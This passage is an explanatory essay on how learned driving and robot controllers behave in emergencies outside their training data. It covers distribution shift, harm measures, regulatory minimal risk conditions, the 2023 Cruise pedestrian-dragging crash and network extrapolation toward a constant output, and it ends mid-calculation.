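# Steering Learned Controllers Toward the Least Harmful Response in Situations Outside Their Training

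## The problem of an emergency outside the training data

A learned controller is a system that chooses physical or digital actions with a model fitted to data, such as the neural network that drives a robotaxi or moves a robot arm in a warehouse. Engineers build controllers this way because nobody can write a rule for every street and every kitchen, while recordings of people driving and handling things are plentiful. But those recordings don't cover every emergency. A robotaxi will eventually come upon a flooded underpass or a lorry shedding its load, and nothing in its training data will settle what it should do. Designers who want the least harmful response have to prepare for such an emergency without knowing what it will be.

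### How designers fit a controller to data

A controller's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The policy is written as π(a | s), the probability that the controller picks action a in situation s. Designers train the policy by imitation, reward, or both.

In imitation learning they record an expert, usually a human driver or operator, and adjust the network until its actions match the recorded ones. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, searches for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

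maximise E over (s, a) in D of [ log π(a | s) ]

Here D is the set of recordings and E is an average over it. A situation absent from D contributes nothing to that average, so the formula does not constrain what the policy does there.

In reinforcement learning the designers write a reward, a number that scores what happens at each moment, and the network improves by trial and error, usually in simulation. The aim is the policy with the highest expected total:

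maximise E [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

R is the reward at time t, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined both objectives for driving, using more than 100,000 miles of recorded trips in San Francisco. Their reward was a simple penalty that grew as the car came within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. On the hardest test scenarios, the combination produced over 38% fewer failures, meaning collisions and departures from the road, than imitation alone. Their explanation is that recordings carry no explicit information about which responses are dangerous, so a policy that only imitates may respond unpredictably in a rare situation.

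A reward guides the policy only in the situations that occur during training. In that simulator, the other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car, so the policy never encountered a cyclist who swerved because the car did. The reward also measured only distances, not speed, so a slow scrape and a fast crash scored about the same.

A controller can leave its training data during ordinary driving, without any emergency. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a widely used driving simulator, explains that training minimises error in situations the expert reached, but in use the controller's own small errors move it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where the errors can grow. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, show how large the gap can be on a routine task, turning at a junction. Starting from frames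 of a recorded human drive, four leading driving models planned the turn successfully in 86–95% of cases. When the same models controlled the car through simulated junctions, they passed only 9–68% of the turns, even under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%, so the junctions themselves don't explain the failures. Even rotating the car by four degrees at the junction entry made three models fail between about a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise completed, though only when the rotation went to one side, which differed between models. The streets were simulated, though rebuilt from real recordings.

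### Three kinds of novelty

Engineers call a situation out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data used to train the controller, and they call the change between training and use a distribution shift. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that there is no agreed test for when data count as OOD. For a controller, it helps to ask whether the change is in how the world looks, how the vehicle responds, or what an action leads to.

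When snow covers a road, it hides the lane markings, and the camera image resembles nothing in the training recordings. The lane still has the same shape, and the right path through it may be the same too.

When tyres slip, the same turn of the wheel moves the vehicle differently. *VLM-CASE* (2026) compared controllers that all handled dry and wet roads. On snow, the ones that kept a fixed assumption about grip slid out of the lane in curves at 50 km/h and above, while the one that received information about the snow slowed before each curve and completed the route. In a racing test in *AD-MPCC* (2026), three of four controllers crashed at the first slippery stretch of track. The fourth, which re-estimated the behaviour of its tyres as it drove, did not. These controllers calculate their actions from an explicit model of the car, so the failures can be clearly traced to a wrong assumption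 about grip.

The remaining kind is harder to spot. The tyres grip and nothing in the scene is very strange, but a familiar action has a new consequence. Pulling into the next lane to pass an obstacle is common in a car's training data. If the obstacle fills both lanes, the same manoeuvre ends in a crash, so the car should stop and wait. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests such cases in simulation, pairing each altered route with a familiar version at the same location. Across seven learned models, the success rate was 22.8% lower on average on the altered routes. The four strongest models lost most on routes that required behaviour rare in the training data, where a score combining driving quality and success fell by 53.6%. One model crashed into a wall that blocked the whole road after changing lanes to get round it.

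Perception errors cannot explain all of these failures. PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, lost 69.5% of its score on fully blocked roads. The situations were solvable, since a rule-based planner with similar information succeeded on 95% of the altered routes, though the researchers had extended it to handle them.

One event can belong to several kinds at once. Snow, for example, hides the road markings and also reduces grip. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) allows for the same overlap in robot arms. It counts a change as visual if the camera images differ and as behavioural if an expert would now act differently, so a single change can be both. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) instead splits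 each step of interaction into five parts. It classifies snow already on the ground as part of the starting state of the world and reserves "observation" for changes in the sensor, such as a moved camera.

The labels are useful mainly because they show that robustness to one kind of change carries over poorly to another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for a simulated robot hand. For one learning method, more severe colour changes raised the performance loss from about 24% to 30%, while more severe changes of camera position raised it from about 17% to 81%. A designer who tested only colour changes would have overestimated the method's robustness.

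The robot-arm benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) separates 22 changes that are in place before a task starts from 20 that arise while the robot is working, such as an object that moves or a camera that fails. Many emergencies also arise during a task and leave no time for retraining.

### Not knowing, and chance

A controller that could detect gaps in its knowledge would have a reason to be careful. But lack of knowledge is only one of two sources of uncertainty, and they call for different treatment. The other is chance in the world itself. A pedestrian at the kerb may or may not step out, and a million more recordings of pedestrians at kerbs would not settle which. If the figure at the kerb is instead a man on stilts, and the data contain nobody on stilts, the controller's forecast is unreliable because it lacks knowledge that more data could supply. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it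 can arise even when the world has not changed. Sinha and colleagues note that a model may predict badly on rare inputs even when training and use follow the same distribution, because a finite dataset contains so few of them.

The common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble: several models that designers train on the same task from different random starts. Where the data pin down the answer, the models tend to agree. Elsewhere each fills the gap in its own way, and they tend to scatter. If model m forecasts the pedestrian's position with mean μₘ and spread σₘ², the uncertainty of the whole ensemble splits into two parts:

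total variance = average of σₘ² + variance of μₘ

The average spread estimates chance, and the disagreement between the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. The spread should be large for the pedestrian, and the disagreement should be large for the man on stilts. But the disagreement may be small even when the models are wrong, because models trained on the same data share blind spots and can all give the same wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues warn that confidence measures are hard to keep accurate under distribution shift, and that image classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence on OOD inputs.

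### A model's error and a system's failure

Even a measure of uncertainty that works describes only the model, whereas harm comes from the whole machine. Sinha and colleagues imagine a delivery drone whose vision network overlooks objects unlike those in its training data. If it misses a bird of an unfamiliar breed far away, probably nothing happens. If it misses a nearby tree, the drone may crash. The same model makes both errors, but their consequences depend on distance, speed and whether anything else on board catches the mistake. They also depend on how long the errors last. The drone may tolerate one missed detection, but a network trained on daytime images will keep missing objects all night.

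A controller can also fail when it perceives the scene correctly. On a blocked road in tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, the model TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed. Measuring its perception accuracy would not have revealed this failure. So an alarm that sounds at every unfamiliar input would stop the drone for distant birds and fail to sound before some crashes.

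A controller also cannot decline to respond. A program that labels photographs can return "unknown", but a car travelling at 50 km/h keeps moving if it receives no command. To limit harm, the system must therefore detect that the situation is new, choose a response, still be able to carry it out, and end in a state that stays safe.

An emergency can be hard to notice because some changes are invisible until the vehicle acts. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case in which a camera is mirrored while the starting positions swap sides in proportion, so each image appears exactly as often as before and only movement can reveal the change. Similarly, in the snowy bend example, ice can look like a wet road, and the first real evidence may be the skid. If the car does detect the loss of grip, slowing early is better than braking hard in the curve. But once the car is in the bend too fast, the tyres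 cannot supply the force to hold the lane, whatever the controller plans. Even if the car manages to stop, it is still in danger just beyond a blind bend, because the next driver may slide into it. Sinha and colleagues raise the same worry about a drone whose emergency landing puts it on a busy road.

### Stopping safely or carrying on

Engineers of brakes and steering faced an older version of this problem when deciding what a machine should do if part of it breaks. A fail-safe system gives up its function and moves to a defined condition that poses no unreasonable risk. For an automated car, this is often a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that the car enters when it cannot continue a trip. A fail-operational system keeps working, perhaps at reduced ability.

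Engineers use "fail-operational" in two senses. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) reserves it for a system that still delivers its full normal performance, and uses "fail-degraded" for one that continues with reduced performance, like a car engine in limp-home mode. Other engineers also call a system "fail-operational" if it provides only a bare minimum of service. The broader sense is more useful for emergencies, where the practical choice is between stopping and continuing in some form.

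An example from Stolte and colleagues shows why the level of description matters. Two electric motors steer a car, and one develops a fault and goes limp, which is fail-safe behaviour for that motor. The steering as a whole is fail-operational in the strict sense if the other motor can supply all the force the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply only part of that force but enough to drive safely.

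Designers of learned controllers can use this vocabulary, but it does not give them the same assurance. Each label holds only for a stated combination of faults, and the definitions assume that the designers have specified the system sufficiently and considered all its technical limits. In an OOD emergency, every component may be working as designed, but the designers did not foresee the situation.

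### Inside the network or around it

Designers can intervene in two places. One is training, where they can change the data, the reward or the way the network handles uncertainty. Adding a reward to imitation was one such change. Gao and colleagues tried another on a lane-keeping model. They trained 5% of its parameters further, first on driving logs and then on situations that the model had driven itself into, and its pass rate on turns in one simulator rose from 19% to 76%. Such methods need no separate alarm, because the network outputs the cautious action directly, if training has produced one. They depend on that caution carrying over to situations that nobody could include in training.

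Alternatively, designers can leave the network as it is and add a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the learned controller is reliable, and a fallback to take over when it isn't, such as a simpler controller or a person. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that robots will need such mechanisms however good their training becomes, because everyday settings are so varied that a deployed robot will eventually meet a situation that leads it into error. He points to autonomous driving, where he attributes reliability in rare cases to many safeguards working together, never to one model or more data alone. His argument rests on experience, and the safeguards also have limits. Sinha and colleagues consider provable safety virtually unattainable for autonomous systems without restrictive assumptions.

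A machine's behaviour before anything goes wrong also affects how much it has to rely on either approach. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a drone that avoids aggressive manoeuvres in regions where it has little data stays closer to conditions its model can handle and needs its fallback less often.

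## What the least harmful response is, and why stopping is not always it

Designers need a way to compare harms before they can steer a controller toward the least harmful response. In automated driving, they have mostly settled on the simpler rule that a car should stop when it cannot safely continue. This works on many roads, but a stopped car can be in danger or in the way, and a car that moves again to find a better place can do more damage than one that stays where it is.

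### Harm as an expected cost

Engineers usually measure risk by multiplying how likely a bad outcome is by how bad it would be. Adding this up over every outcome o that could follow action a in situation s gives the expected harm:

H(a, s) = Σₒ P(o | s, a) · C(o)

P is the probability of the outcome and C is its severity on a common scale. The least harmful response is the action with the lowest H among those the vehicle can still carry out.

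Suppose a robotaxi has just hit something and come to rest in its lane. (The numbers here are invented.) Staying there costs 2, which covers the blocked traffic and the chance that another driver runs into the car. Pulling over costs 0.5 if nobody is under the car and 100 if someone is. If p is the probability that someone is there, the expected cost of pulling over is

0.5(1 − p) + 100p = 0.5 + 99.5p

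The expected harm of pulling over is below 2, the expected harm of staying, only if p, the probability that someone is under the car, is below 1.5/99.5, or about 1.5%. If the estimated probability that nobody is underneath is 98%, the car should therefore stay where it is. On a fast road, where other drivers are more likely to hit a stationary car, staying might have an expected harm of 10, and pulling over would then be better for any p up to about 9.5%.

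The car may also be able to wait for someone to check the camera images before it moves. Say p is 5% and waiting adds 0.2 to the expected harm. If the check is always right, the car pulls over in the 95% of cases where nobody is there and stays put in the others, for an expected harm of about 0.8. Staying put without checking has an expected harm of 2, and pulling over at once about 5.5. Even if the check missed a trapped person one time in four, checking first would do no worse than staying put, as long as it never raised a false alarm.

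The formula has gaps that matter most in an unfamiliar emergency. It covers only the outcomes that the designers thought to list, and its probabilities come from models that may be unreliable in that situation. The severities are moral judgements, since somebody has to decide how many minutes of blocked traffic, perhaps with an ambulance caught in it, are as bad as a broken leg. The formula also counts an injury to a passenger the same as an injury to a pedestrian, even though only the passenger chose to get into the robotaxi, unless the designers give them different weights.

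A fleet of automated vehicles can also have a low average risk over many trips and still respond to one rare kind of crash in the worst possible way. Such a fleet could meet the standard in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU and defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

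### The minimal risk condition

Regulators and carmakers mostly specify a state for a vehicle to reach in an emergency, rather than asking it to calculate expected harm. The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, a vocabulary of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering association. It means a stable, stopped state to which either a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash.

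*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk remaining in a J3016 "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope. The definition also mentions only crashes, but a pedestrian pinned under a car, or a patient in an ambulance stuck behind it, can come to harm without a further crash.

EU law defines the minimal risk condition in nearly the same words and describes the manoeuvre that leads to it as one that minimises risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules this March but left both definitions unchanged. It added that cars that park themselves must go directly to a minimal risk condition if they detect that they have been damaged. The 2022 regulation makes some allowance for a bad stopping place.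 Once the car is stationary, an operator on board may ask it to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h, and a remote operator may do the same if it is safe.

Some stops are much easier for a vehicle to carry out than others. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for these manoeuvres, classes a straight stop and a stop in lane as the two simplest types. A car with failing sensors may still manage either, since it needs no gap in the next lane and no clear shoulder, but both leave it standing in traffic.

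Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first regulation on fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying treaty on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If more than a fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it takes effect around the end of January 2027.

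The UN text uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". According to the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the regulation sets out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. The drafters expect a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps hazard lights. Their examples of acceptable end states include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. These options differ greatly in risk and in how much the car has to perceive correctly on the way.

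The manufacturer therefore has to justify its own choice. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on in-service monitoring and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also run audited safety management systems and show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

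Monitoring could reveal bad stopping places, but only if somebody reports them. The UN text makes manufacturers report a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE commented in April 2026 that the text requires no report when a vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur during the stop. A car that stopped in the middle lane of a motorway would count as a success under that reporting item.

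A companion text has one much more specific provision. The United States belongs to a separate treaty on vehicle rules, under which each country decides through its own process whether to adopt a new global regulation, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The draft that NHTSA published for comment would have cars remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' association, objected that this seems to assume such an agent will be nearby, while emergency response times vary widely across the country. The objection has some force on a fast road at night, but a crash in San Francisco shows why the drafters might want such a rule.

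### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

That evening a driverless robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in the lane next to the kerb. A Nissan with a human driver waited beside it. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent.

The light turned green, and the robotaxi and the Nissan accelerated across the junction. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against the signal, just under eight seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi sped up as she crossed its lane because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. She did clear the lane in time, but oncoming traffic then blocked her path and she stopped in front of the Nissan, which struck her at about 35 km/h without braking.

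The robotaxi's software forecast paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for this possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi sent its braking and steering commands half a second later, and hit her at about 30 km/h. Its front left wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.8 seconds after first contact, with her underneath.

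At this point the car had stopped and only needed to stay there, but it moved again after about a twentieth of a second. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why. After a collision, the software chose between staying stopped and pulling over out of traffic, based on which other road users were involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and commanded a pullover. The car dragged the woman forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h, twice the speed that EU rules allow when a stopped car moves to a better spot at an operator's request.

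The pedestrian's trapped legs made a wheel slip, and the software responded to the abnormal motion by bringing the car gradually to a stop. Koopman reports that the pullover might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, dragging her further. The software never recognised that a person was under the car, although her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

Exponent found that a map error also contributed. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the car failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to take it. Pulling over therefore had little or no benefit. In the invented example, pulling over saves at most 1.5. If it saves nothing, the car should stay put for any value of p.

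The misreading matters more for other emergencies. Even a carefully chosen threshold of 1.5% will not help if the software treats the collision as a kind that could not leave anyone under the vehicle. According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The components worked as designed, but the design did not handle this situation.

Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman, but Koopman disputes that the first impact was unavoidable. He cites Exponent's own calculation that braking when she entered the lane would have avoided contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. He also argues that a car should slow down when a pedestrian is in trouble in the next lane, because nobody can predict where she will end up. Some Cruise staff called the demand to track her through such an impact an "insane hypothetical", but slowing down earlier didn't require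 the car to predict how she would fall. If Koopman is right, the least harmful response was to slow down several seconds before the emergency reached the robotaxi's lane.

Koopman advises that, immediately after a collision, a car should establish where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone under the car, before it moves, and should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. In the invented example, looking first was by far the best option. Koopman plausibly suspects that the designers gave too much weight to clearing the road because earlier Cruise robotaxis had been heavily criticized for blocking traffic.

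Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that, by its account, would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that, because of the flaw, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive for a very long time before such a problem appeared in its record. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation after Cruise had ceased operating, counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which only five were collisions and three caused injuries.

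### Cars that stopped and stayed

A robotaxi can also do harm by stopping and staying stopped, so the lesson of the Cruise crash can't simply be that it should do so. Around nine in the evening on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began reporting to police that driverless taxis run by Baidu, a Chinese internet and AI company, were stopping across the city. More than 100 stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Some stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, an elevated road without traffic lights, with other vehicles passing on both sides. Some passengers were afraid to get out.

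Police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" and gave no details, so it is unclear whether the software stopped the cars as a precaution or the cars lost the ability to drive. Either way, they were stable and stopped, which meets most of the definition of a minimal risk condition. It is much more doubtful that being stopped on a fast road reduced the risk of a crash.

Police reported no injuries, but that does not show that stopping was the right response. A car stopped in a fast middle lane is at serious risk of a rear-end crash, and expected harm depends on that risk, not on whether a crash happens.

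A calculation for one car also leaves out what happens when many stop at once. A company can reach one stranded car quickly, but perhaps not a hundred. One passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and when the passenger pressed the emergency button, the reply was that help was on its way. The passenger eventually got out alone. Cars that run the same software can all stop for the same reason, as Waymo's did during a San Francisco power cut the previous December, and each stop then does more harm.

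Stopping can also do more harm the longer it lasts. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, Waymo robotaxis sat in gridlock until their batteries apparently ran out. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) cites news reports and social media videos that showed the cars stopped along stretches of road and in junctions full of pedestrians. Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach and clear them.

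At first, waiting in the queue was the only sensible thing for these cars to do, and they had not misjudged a collision. But each minute of waiting used up charge they needed to move out of the way later. A driver with a nearly empty tank might have turned into a side street while that was still possible. A controller that compares only the immediate drawbacks of waiting and moving has no basis for leaving the queue early.

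Two Waymo cars caught fire the same weekend after driving over small fireworks. One was carrying a passenger, who got out unhurt. Driving over a small object is usually harmless, and swerving around it may be worse, but here the familiar action had a new consequence, and braking would probably have been better.

All the numbers in the invented example depend on the situation. The harm from stopping might be 2 on a quiet street, much higher on a ring road, and higher still if a hundred other cars have stopped or the battery is running down. Sometimes every available action leads to serious harm, and the controller can only choose the least bad one.

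### Reversibility and the do-nothing baseline

Designers would benefit from a measure of harm that did not require them to assign a value to every outcome in advance. One idea is to prefer actions that can be undone. Stopping a car, for example, is usually reversible in a way that crashing it is not. A controller that avoided irreversible steps would be cautious even about damage its designers never thought to list.

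Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli made a related idea precise in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the controller a set of auxiliary goals besides its main task and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the controller could still collect for goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The controller maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty. A larger λ makes it more conservative.

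A household robot might be able to reach the sink faster by knocking over a vase. Breaking the vase would leave the robot unable to achieve any goal that requires the vase to be intact, so the penalty discourages the shortcut even though nobody told the robot that vases matter. In small simulated grid worlds, the method produced cautious behaviour even when the auxiliary goals were randomly generated.

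It works because doing nothing is harmless in that kitchen. A car at 50 km/h keeps moving if it does nothing. Suppose a wall blocks the road and the only auxiliary goal is to reach the depot, worth 10. If the car does nothing, it hits the wall and can never reach the depot, so Q(∅) is 0. If it brakes, it can still get there a little late, so Q is 9. The penalty is therefore 9 for braking and 0 for hitting the wall. The penalty is meant to prevent damage, but here it discourages braking, and it grows with the value that braking preserves.

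The obvious fix is to penalise only losses of ability. Braking then incurs no penalty, but neither does hitting the wall, because the baseline already includes the crash. So the controller will brake only if the ordinary reward favours braking in this emergency.

Designers could instead define doing nothing as standing still. But then stopping in the middle lane of the Wuhan ring road would carry no penalty, because it is the baseline. This baseline also would not have protected the pedestrian in San Francisco, because moving forward 20 feet barely changed what the robotaxi could do afterward. The penalty would reflect her injuries only if at least one auxiliary goal depended on her being unhurt.

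Whether a response counts as reversible also depends on how far ahead the controller predicts. When the traffic jam began, a Waymo car that stopped could easily have started again, so stopping looked reversible. Hours later, its battery was flat and it could not move. A measure of reversibility could have caught this only if it covered a long enough period, rather than just the next step, and used a reasonable forecast of how long the jam would last.

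### Counterfactual harm

Reversibility and attainable utility are both indirect measures. They track what remains possible and leave out how people fare. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm in terms of people's outcomes: an action does harm to the extent that it leaves things worse than they would have been under some default action. If x is the situation, d the default and U a measure of how good an outcome is, the expected harm of action a is

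harm(a, x) = Σ P(y under a, and y′ under d | x) · max{0, U(d, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every pair of outcomes y and y′. The maximum prevents benefits to some people from cancelling harm to others.

Suppose that in 100 similar emergencies, staying put would lead to 10 crashes. Manoeuvre A would prevent five of them and cause none, while manoeuvre B would prevent all 10 but cause five new ones in cases where staying put would have been safe. Both leave five crashes, so if all the crashes are equally severe, the two have the same expected cost. But with staying put as the default, A does no counterfactual harm, while B harms people in five cases out of 100. Someone might reasonably accept B anyway, but many people would want to know about this difference, which expected cost does not show, before they allowed a car to use B.

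The measure also separates harms that the expected-cost formula combines. The Nissan and the robotaxi's first impact had already injured the pedestrian in San Francisco before the pullover began. If the default is to remain stationary, those injuries occur either way, so the measure counts only the additional injury from the dragging, which the decision to pull over caused.

Richens and colleagues connect this to distribution shift with a theorem. For any choice of default action, if there is a situation where the utility function is outcome dependent for the default and some other action, then there is a shift in the distribution of outcomes after which the utility function is harmful. Outcome dependent means roughly that neither action is bound to turn out better, and harmful means that maximising the function can lead to an action that does more harm than an alternative that is at least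 as good on average.

A construction in the paper shows that ordinary objectives do not capture how outcomes under different actions are paired. It changes the pairing but keeps the chance of each outcome under each action the same. For example, manoeuvres A and B each lead to five crashes per hundred, compared with 10 for staying put, and differ only in whether the people who crash would also have crashed if they had stayed put. A controller that maximises expected utility rates them equally, however much data it has on crash rates.

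The theorem proves that a harmful shift exists, so designers can't find a utility function of this kind that avoids needless harm however the world changes. It doesn't establish how likely that shift is or how much harm would follow, and a controller might never meet it. The theorem is a reason not to rely on expected outcomes alone, but it isn't a reason to ignore them.

Penalising counterfactual harm directly is difficult in practice because each emergency happens once, so nobody observes what the other action would have led to. The designers need a causal model to fill in the missing outcome, and in an unfamiliar emergency that model may be as unreliable as the controller. Data can sometimes narrow the range of possible outcomes. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that narrows down the answers an expert may choose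 from. This software can cause harm only when the expert would have been right without help, and under certain assumptions researchers can estimate or bound the average harm from recorded decisions. Experts labelling images can create such a record by working alone many times, but there is no comparable record of robotaxis that stayed put with a pedestrian underneath.

By this definition the default action never does any harm, so the choice of default can also determine in advance whether a response counts as harmful. If the default is to stop, the Wuhan cars harmed nobody by stopping, wherever they came to rest, but if it is to keep driving, they may have done considerable harm to passengers and other drivers.

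Richens and colleagues allow the default to vary with the situation, so designers could set it to what a careful human driver would do. EU law already measures unreasonable risk against manually driven vehicles, and the draft global regulation asked for performance at least at the level of "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that nobody has yet defined that driver in measurable terms. The comparison is still clear in the Cruise case, where Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. A driver whose car was failing on the Wuhan ring road would probably have tried to reach the edge of the road. But designers have less evidence of what a careful driver would do in emergencies that have rarely been recorded.

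## What a neural network does by default far from its data

A network still produces an output in situations missing from its data, but training does not constrain what that output is. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows that infinitely many rules can fit the same range of data equally well and still diverge without limit outside it. Designers therefore cannot reliably identify the right rule from good performance inside the range. The network's behaviour outside the range depends on the input features and the type of model they chose.

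If a neural network tends to produce the same default output whenever its input has little in common with the training data, designers can hope to predict that output and could try to make it a cautious one.

### The optimal constant solution

Many researchers expected networks to behave erratically on strange inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As images and texts became less like the training data, the networks' outputs grew more alike and drifted toward a fixed value. That value was often close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that gives the lowest average training loss if the network has to ignore its input:

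f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct answer for example i, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The input doesn't appear in the formula.

The optimal constant solution (OCS) depends on the loss. With squared error, it is the average of the correct answers in the training set. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class, so a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats, dogs and horses would drift toward a probability of one third for each. For a network that predicts a number and a spread for its uncertainty, the OCS is the mean and spread of the correct answers across the whole training set. That spread is usually much wider than the one the network predicts for any familiar input.

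Kang and colleagues tested for this drift on eight datasets, including everyday objects, faces, skin lesions and product reviews. They created some shifts by adding noise or blur, and used natural ones elsewhere, such as training on catalogue pictures of furniture and testing on clip art, or training and testing on skin images from patients in different countries. To score how much a test set differed from the training data, they trained a small separate model to distinguish examples from the two sets. A score of 0.5 meant that this model could not tell them apart, and 1 meant that it always could. The network's outputs were generally closer to the OCS when the score was higher. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers, two common network designs.

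The forecasting networks predicted a larger spread as their inputs became stranger. The simpler explanation that strange inputs just make a network's outputs smaller can't explain this, though smaller outputs would also flatten a classifier's probabilities.

The experiments cover only one type of shift, in which the inputs look different but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Snow that hides lane markings roughly fits this description, but ice that changes how the car responds to the wheel does not. The evidence from product reviews is also weaker, because the researchers enlarged the shift by testing only on reviews that the network had misclassified.

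### Why the constant takes over

Each layer of a typical network multiplies its input by a set of weights, adds a bias that is the same for every input, and passes the result through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights determine how strongly the layer responds to its input.

Training tunes the weights to patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains less of these patterns, so its signal weakens as it passes through each layer. By the last layers, little of the signal may remain, leaving the biases to largely determine the output.

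Kang and colleagues checked these steps on small image networks by rotating handwritten digits and adding noise to photographs. As the images became less like the training data, the weighted signal in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of it lay in the directions to which the weights respond most. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, so that only the constants determined the output, the result was close to the OCS. They found the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

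It is less clear why the biases should add up to the OCS. Kang and colleagues analysed a simplified ReLU network that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and has a single bias at its output. Under their assumptions, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. The bias approximates the OCS if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, but the theorem does not show that they do.

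The drift also has exceptions. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to push a network toward a wrong answer. In a test on handwritten digits, such inputs were less like the training data than ordinary test images, but the outputs moved away from the OCS, and the internal signals grew instead of shrinking. Outputs can also move away from the OCS without an attacker. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved the estimates toward the OCS, but speckled noise moved them away, toward older ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Rain spots on a robotaxi's camera could have a similar effect if they resembled a pattern that its network uses.

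### Making the constant output a cautious one

In most decision tasks, designers can choose what the network predicts, and this choice determines its optimal constant solution (OCS). Kang and colleagues show this with a program that either assigns an image to one of ten classes or abstains. It earns +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

One way to build it is to train a network to predict the reward for each option and then pick the option with the highest prediction. If the ten classes are equally common, any given class is right for a tenth of the images, so its average reward is

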